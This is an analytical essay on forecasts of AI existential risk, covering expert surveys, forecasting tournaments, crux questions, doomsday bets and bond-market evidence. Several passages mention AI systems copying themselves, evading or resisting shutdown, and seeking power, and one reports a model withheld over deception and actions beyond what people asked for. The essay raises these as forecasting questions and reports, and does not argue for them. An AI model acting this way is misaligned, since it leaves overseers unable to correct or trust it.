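| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 90% | 85% |
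| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 2% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Experts A and B give the same answer, although B thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely. At least one participant said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress. If so, even the average answer mixes two different quantities.

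Within weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself, because they will be able to score the answers in 2030 and they trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. They also said that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Both points are fair, but neither recovers the missing probabilities. A better survey would ask people for both their own probability and their prediction of the panel's verdict, as one critic suggested.

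### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. Forecasters have no reference class of similar cases to count. A good theory could take the place of cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Without cases or a theory, forecasters can only ask others to trust their judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that no track record can show whether someone is good at forecasting rare events.

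They support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95 percent sure that the first had the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable."

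But those numbers assume that the two people forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answer the same questions, the luck cancels wherever they agree. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, but 99 percent of them wouldn't help compare the forecasters, because the two forecasts would be identical. An organiser who asked only about events with a true probability below 1 percent would need about a thousand questions, which would make for a large but possible tournament.

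Karger has begun this kind of work with small probabilities whose true values are known. During the interview, he asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger said it was too early to know whether such comparisons help on average.

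Even someone who did well on a thousand such questions might be poor at judging AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to believe this. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same objection to using superforecasters' records to support their estimates of AI risk. This objection is stronger than the sample-size calculation because asking more questions about lightning won't answer it.

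Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that the log score's infinite penalty for a mistaken zero also makes it rational for unsure forecasters to choose the top of their range. That last point is wrong for a proper scoring rule, which rewards reporting the average of the risks a forecaster finds plausible. If someone thinks that risks of 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent are equally plausible, the best report is about 3.4 percent. That is far above the middle value of 0.1, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge in a footnote, but it is the correct probability for that person.

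Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers the broader complaint that such numbers are made up. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased in an unknown direction. The number expresses the balance between outcomes, and anyone can ask separately how much evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object that a government must give its citizens reasons before it restricts what they may do, and that a number without an explanation doesn't meet this requirement.

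Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who reject the numbers make forecasts anyway, in vaguer words such as "negligible". She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic thinks has a 1 percent chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least 1 in 100,000. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports her case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and might become small.

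Her historical example is less convincing. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, when some commentators still said it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but choosing a case because the disaster happened is the practice Lerch and colleagues warn against. To judge the site fairly, we would also need its forecasts for possible invasions that did not happen.

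The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think restrictions would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much. One reader of their essay objected that uncertainty counts against both sides. Anyone who says that nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent has to accept that nobody can justify 0.01 percent either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify doing so.

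How much this matters depends on how burdensome the policy is. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe if the risk is 10 percent, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is 0.1 percent. If the measure is worthwhile even at the lower figure, both forecasters from the start of this section can support it. They would have to settle their disagreement before agreeing on a long halt to AI development.

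## Using nearer questions to judge the distant one

If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, a decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about who is right. They may learn more from a crux, a nearer question whose answer would change someone's view of the distant one. If they can agree now on something that would worry the optimist or reassure the pessimist by 2030, they can test their views well before 2100.

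The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with two groups. Its 2022 tournament collected short-run and long-run forecasts from the same participants, so that the short-run forecasts could later help in judging the long-run ones. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views.

### What an answer is worth

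To measure a crux, a forecaster gives the probability u of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the probability c that the nearer question resolves "yes", and the probability u₁ of catastrophe if it does. The probability u₀ of catastrophe if the answer is "no" then follows, because the two conditional risks have to average out to the present one:

c·u₁ + (1 − c)·u₀ = u.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28 percent. If it doesn't, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7 percent. She can't expect to become more worried on average, because a 35 percent chance of going up 8 points and a 65 percent chance of going down 4.3 points cancel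 out.

The value of information (VOI) measures how far the answer is likely to move her in either direction. The following formula reproduces the published figures for Alice:

VOI = c·K(u₁, u) + (1 − c)·K(u₀, u),

where K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], with logarithms to base 10.

K(q, p) is the improvement in log score that someone who now believes q expects from changing an old forecast of p to q. The VOI is therefore how much Alice expects the answer to improve her score on the question about 2100. She expects an improvement of 0.0080 from a "yes" and 0.0027 from a "no", which comes to 0.0045 when weighted by their chances. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give an expected improvement of −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u), or 0.217. Her crux gives about 2 percent of that, which is about as good as the questions that ranked highest among the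 people in the study who were most worried about AI.

A dramatic event can make a poor crux if it is unlikely enough. The median sceptic in the study would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25 percent chance of happening, so they will probably learn almost nothing from the question. Rosenberg and colleagues call events like this "red flags" and list them separately.

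The averaging rule also limits the chance people can give to a large change in their estimate. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect to be alarmed, because they can give at most a 1 in 200 chance to evidence that would take them to 20 percent. It is consistent for someone at 20 percent to expect to be reassured, since they can give up to an 80 percent chance to evidence that would take them down to 0.1 percent.

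The ideal question for settling a disagreement between two people is one where they agree on what each answer would imply but disagree about which answer is likely. Suppose one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1 percent if it didn't. They differ only over the chance of such growth, which the first puts at 1 percent and the second at 44 percent. Learning whether the growth had happened would therefore remove almost all of their disagreement.

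### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and similar subjects. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the two figures are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

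According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone and then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later stages brought the two groups together. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute paid prizes for persuasive written arguments and used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions.

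These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would be a very slow way to choose between these groups. If no AI disaster kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, the odds that the experts are the better guide should fall by about a third of one percent. If none does by 2050, they should fall by only about 4 percent.

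After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remains when both groups assume AGI by 2070.

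Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. They find it less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do this on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. The paper points out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

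The first of these observations is weak evidence for motivated reasoning, because someone who thinks the danger begins only once AI surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to explain this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) also reports that people who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for biological and nuclear disasters, which is harder to explain this way too. AI might contribute to those disasters, but the pattern also fits a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is.

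Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. One doubted that anybody changes their mind in a slow comment thread, and another said that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject. According to another comment, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

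People who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the fifth who predicted best put extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with a median of 3 percent for all the experts, but that fifth was five people. Superforecasters did better on this measure because they predicted other superforecasters well, and many of them may already have known each other's opinions.

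### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
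|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

Each row gives a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts, from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, but the true combined ratio is much smaller because the results aren't independent. A general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores at once. Still, a reader who used to trust the two groups equally on the pace of AI should now trust the experts more.

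The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change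 slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate people gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a reader can't at present dismiss either the high or the low estimates as the work of bad forecasters.

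This result doesn't show that short-run accuracy is unrelated to long-run judgment. With a sample of 169 people, researchers can reliably detect only correlations larger than about 0.2, and with 30 AI experts, only much larger ones. The 38 questions also mixed AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and how well someone judges hydrogen prices may have little to do with how well they judge AI. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-run forecasters believe about 2100. Testing whether they are right would require accuracy scores for forecasts many decades ahead, and hardly any exist.

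*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out which kinds of forecaster predict AI progress best. It cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Two such failures in the same direction are a good reason to raise forecasts of AI progress. The report describes extending these methods to distant questions as an unsolved problem.

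### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. They chose people because they disagreed, so the groups don't represent superforecasters and experts in general. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

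The distant question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent.

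The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because of how governments and the public were responding to AI.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. People spent only about ten minutes on each answer for most of these questions. The table gives median answers for some of the questions, all of which resolve in 2030. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always satisfy the averaging rule.

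| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
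| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

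The METR question was among the best for bringing the groups together. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. The medians in the table show that the gap stays wide whatever METR finds. The concerned group would say 25 percent and the sceptics 1 percent if METR finds these abilities, and about 23 and 0.1 percent if it doesn't.

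This change looks small in percentage points but large as a ratio. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, and the concerned group's estimate would then be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times. The ratio could matter more than the percentage-point gap to a government deciding whether a 1 percent risk is already too high. Several sceptics said during the project that a 1 percent risk was.

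For each group, the most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. This may be sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably learned something. But an outsider learns only whom each group trusts, not what evidence would persuade those people. The groups' other favourite questions hardly overlapped. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in making AI follow human intentions, and the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

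Some much-discussed questions, including those about rapid American growth and mandatory testing of AI systems before release, were not informative for the median person in either group. Citing growth statistics is therefore probably of little use when the two groups argue about catastrophe. Each person's own best question was more informative. For the median participant, it was about 5 percent as informative as knowing in advance whether catastrophe would occur in the concerned group, and 10 percent among the sceptics.

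### Why the gap persisted

The two sides seem to have listened to each other, so a failure to listen is a poor explanation for their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers moderated about 35 hour-long video calls between members of the two groups, and at the end each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

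Adversarial collaborations often fail to convert opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the participating scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

The groups differed much less about the very long run. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The two sides share some common ground, but these answers don't show that they disagree only about dates, because the thousand-year question also covers outcomes much milder than existential catastrophe.

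The two groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that they also considered the world more resilient to catastrophe. The concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

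The concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics did. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that they have to, because anyone who predicts a break with all of history needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader answered that this doesn't make such arguments any more reliable, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. I think both are right, which is why a demonstration that confirms one step of the theory would be so useful. The sceptics said they would give weight to such demonstrations.

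### Which questions have moved

Most of the questions don't resolve until 2030, but one, about AI solving novel mathematical problems, has in effect already come true. AI systems have solved several famous problems since the published forecasts ended in May 2023. The sceptics were closer on this question, with a median forecast of 20 percent against the concerned group's 10 percent. But the sceptics said they would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent after a "yes" and 0.10 percent after a "no". The concerned group said 20 percent after a "yes" and 24 percent after a "no". By both groups' own estimates, even this striking advance should hardly have changed their minds about catastrophe.

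The answer to the METR question still appears likely to be "no". In October 2026 METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. If the answer is still "no" in 2030, the median concerned participant should become slightly less worried.

Another question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it seeks power. The sceptics put the probability at 5 percent and the concerned group at 30 percent. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, but the company withheld the model from customers without destroying it, and its stated concerns were deception and actions beyond what people had asked for. Whoever resolves the question in 2030 will have to decide whether cases like this count.

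People may also have had different events in mind when they gave their conditional forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues mention Alex Lawsen's suggestion that, on a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who expects AI to be dangerous might imagine a system fighting off a government, while someone who doesn't might imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the definition. When the harmless incident happens, the first person may say it wasn't what they meant, and neither will update as promised.

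The conditional forecasts also don't show what would cause a catastrophe. If someone's estimate rises on the assumption that the government will regulate AI, they may think governments will regulate only if AI has already become alarming or, less likely, that regulation is harmful. Most participants seem to have reasoned in the first way, so it would be a mistake to use their answers as a list of policies that raise or lower the risk.

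People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format they answer in. In a public survey connected with the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but another commenter replied that we still don't know how much less. Even a far smaller effect could matter for a value-of-information figure that depends on the difference between 0.10 and 0.12 percent.

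### Fast progress is not the same as danger

The main weakness of the nearer questions graded so far is that most of those about AI measure how quickly it improves. A catastrophe requires both that AI becomes powerful and that powerful AI turns out to be disastrous, and someone can be right about the first but wrong about the second.

Almost none of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration was about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. If we assume that only such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and divide each group's final risk estimate by these figures, the risk given powerful AI is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. The ratio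 between the two estimates is about 170, the same as before the division.

The timing of powerful AI can matter, because an earlier arrival leaves more years in which things could go wrong before 2100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks fast and slow progress equally likely and gives a 20 percent chance that powerful AI is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 50 percent with fast progress and 10 percent with slow progress. The reader's total risk is then 6 percent. If AI gets surprising test scores that are four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, the chance of fast progress rises to 80 percent and the total risk to 8.4 percent. The total can't go above 10 percent however many more tests AI passes, because the tests aren't evidence about whether powerful AI is dangerous.

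The superforecasters' poor forecasts of the four AI results should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the risk somewhat, because they make early AGI seem more likely. But they don't justify adopting the experts' estimate, since an optimist who expects powerful AI to cure diseases and leave humans in charge would have predicted the same test scores.

Those scores could count for more if the experts were right because they understand AI better in general, since that understanding might extend to its dangers. The near-zero correlations don't support this idea so far. The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence about skill over five to eight years, though they too are mostly about progress. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

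A better crux would be about how AI systems behave once they are capable. For example, both sides could estimate in advance the chance that most models able to survive without human help will resist shutdown in realistic tests. Suppose the pessimist said 60 percent and the optimist 10 percent. If most of the models did resist, the odds in the pessimist's favour would be multiplied by 6, and if not, they would fall by more than half. Very few of the questions asked so far come close to this. The best of them, the METR question, covers whether AI could evade shutdown but not whether it would try.

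## What bets and market prices can reveal

Bets might reveal more about people's beliefs than surveys do, because a wrong bet loses money. But an ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. Suppose a pessimist and a sceptic each stake $100. If humanity survives, the sceptic gains $100. If it doesn't, nobody is left to pay the pessimist. The pessimist can only lose, and so should refuse the bet however high the risk is.

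### Paying the pessimist first

A sceptic can bet with a pessimist on the end of the world by paying at the start and being repaid more if the world survives. The pessimist can then spend the money while there is still time. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with aims unlike ours has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would win even after a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors there.

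To work out what such a bet implies, suppose the sceptic pays X now and receives Y after T years if the world survives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't, and r the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) that both people could get elsewhere. The repayment is worth (1 − p)Y/(1 + r)^T today. The bet is fair when this equals X, which gives

p = 1 − (X/Y)(1 + r)^T.

Anyone who thinks the risk is higher than p should want to take the money, and anyone who thinks it is lower should want to pay it. Caplan's terms look like even odds, but nearly 13 years of interest make a large difference. So does the chance that the pessimist fails to pay in a world that survives:

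| Real interest rate | Break-even risk if repayment is certain | Break-even risk with a 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | none (the sceptic should refuse) |

Invested at 5.5 percent above inflation, $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet, and Caplan saw the wager mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 6 percent above inflation would gain by taking the money, even if they were certain that the world would survive.

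The risk of default is hard to separate from the pessimist's beliefs. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected to his views about AI, since someone who expects the end has less reason to save for 2030. Collateral would protect the sceptic, but the bet only works as an unsecured loan, because a pessimist who has to lock away $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end.

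The bet also doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the risk at 35 percent or more. He said at the time that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view. Caplan had never lost a bet, and Yudkowsky, who had just lost two worth thousands of dollars, half-jokingly wanted Caplan's record on the side of survival. With a stake of $100, a motive like that can easily matter more than the money.

Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms until 2026, when Greg Colbourn took $250 and promised to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). If we round the term up to four years and use a 2 percent real interest rate, Colbourn breaks even if the risk of the world ending is 46 percent, or about 14 percent a year. The 2017 bet required only about 3 percent a year, so Colbourn needs to be much more pessimistic than Yudkowsky did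 for the bet to make financial sense.

Bets on fast growth avoid most of these problems. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The MacAskill side wins if American output per person grows by at least 15 percent in any year through 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). That side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. The figure rises only to about 22 percent if the growth would also make them 15 percent richer, so that they value each dollar proportionately less.

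### Bonds as doomsday bets

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. It differs little, so the same reasoning applies to bond markets. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond pays now and benefits only if the world survives long enough for them to spend the money.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected either doom or explosive growth would therefore demand much higher real interest rates. If you expect to be far richer in ten years, you have little reason to save today. If you expect to be dead, you have little reason either. With fewer people willing to save, borrowers have to offer more. In a simple form,

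r ≈ ρ + h + g/σ,

where ρ is impatience, h is the yearly hazard of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. (Chow and colleagues include h in ρ.) With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1, growth of 1 percent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent, the rate rises to 31 percent. If growth stays at 1 percent but people expect a 10 percent yearly chance of extinction, the rate is about 12 percent.

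The growth half of the argument has some direct support. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds and forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries, and found that real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. For the extinction half, they rely on earlier research about mortality and saving.

Basil Halperin put the 30-year US real interest rate at 2.75 percent in an interview on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within the historical range. He took this to mean that investors don't expect anything like 30 percent growth in the next decade or two. He also said that growth of 5 percent would be astounding by historical standards, but that a rise to that level would be hard to detect in interest rates.

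Most forecasts of doom are even harder to detect in market prices. If a bond matures in T years and extinction has a chance P of happening before then, the bond loses a share P of its value, so its annual yield must rise by −ln(1 − P)/T. The table shows how much this would add to real yields if every investor believed the forecast.

| Forecast of extinction | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
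|---|---|---|
| 10% over 100 years | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 20% over 75 years | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% within 3 years, none afterwards | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The last forecast would have a noticeable effect, at least on the 10-year yield. The effects of the first two would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements. In the simple equation, if impatience and growth each contribute 1 point, a real rate of 2.75 percent is consistent with a hazard of 0.75 percent a year, or 20 percent over 30 years. But the rate is not evidence of such a high risk, because a slightly different value of ρ or σ would also explain it.

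### What yields do when laboratories release models

Changes in yields may be easier to interpret than their level. If investors take radical change from AI seriously, yields should move when a new model shows how fast AI is improving. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for such movements around major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

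Yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the simple theory predicts that impressive models should push yields up. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields changed around those dates. After correcting for the many bonds they tested, they found that if releases made no difference, changes as extreme as the real ones would occur about 4 percent of the time within 15 trading days either side of a release. Within 30 days either side, the figure was 13 percent, which is weak evidence.

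They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier. In the shorter window, chance would produce changes that extreme less than 1 percent of the time. The other 13 releases had no clear effect.

A simple model in which everyone shares the same fortunes implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance adds up to 2.9 points. For it to fall that far, investors must have put the yearly chance at 2.9 percent or more in late 2022, unless other news kept pushing it back up. This is hard to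 believe, and Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions.

They also checked whether extinction risk alone could explain the price changes. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds that mature on the same day would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. At longer maturities the ratio did change around the releases, so something else must have contributed.

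Economists disagree about how to interpret the movements in bond yields around AI model releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases, rose by about the same amount around open ones, and hardly changed on average. It would be odd for the licence to reverse the effect if investors were responding to the technology alone. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, a difference central to Andrews and Farboodi's account. However, both studies use small samples, which don't cover the same models or quite the same period.

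Falling yields could even be a sign of optimism. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth brings the American government much more tax and requires only a little more spending. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt. Investors might accept lower yields because good news about AI makes that debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the price of insurance against an American default should then have moved too, and they found no strong pattern in it. The gains from AI would also push yields down if they went to wealthy people who saved most of them.

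Interest rates rise in one of Caleb Maresca's models of AI and fall in another. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent. In a later model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In that paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca advises caution about inferring investors' expectations of AI from long-term yields. An economist who can choose a model after seeing the data can reconcile almost any movement in interest rates with almost any belief about AI.

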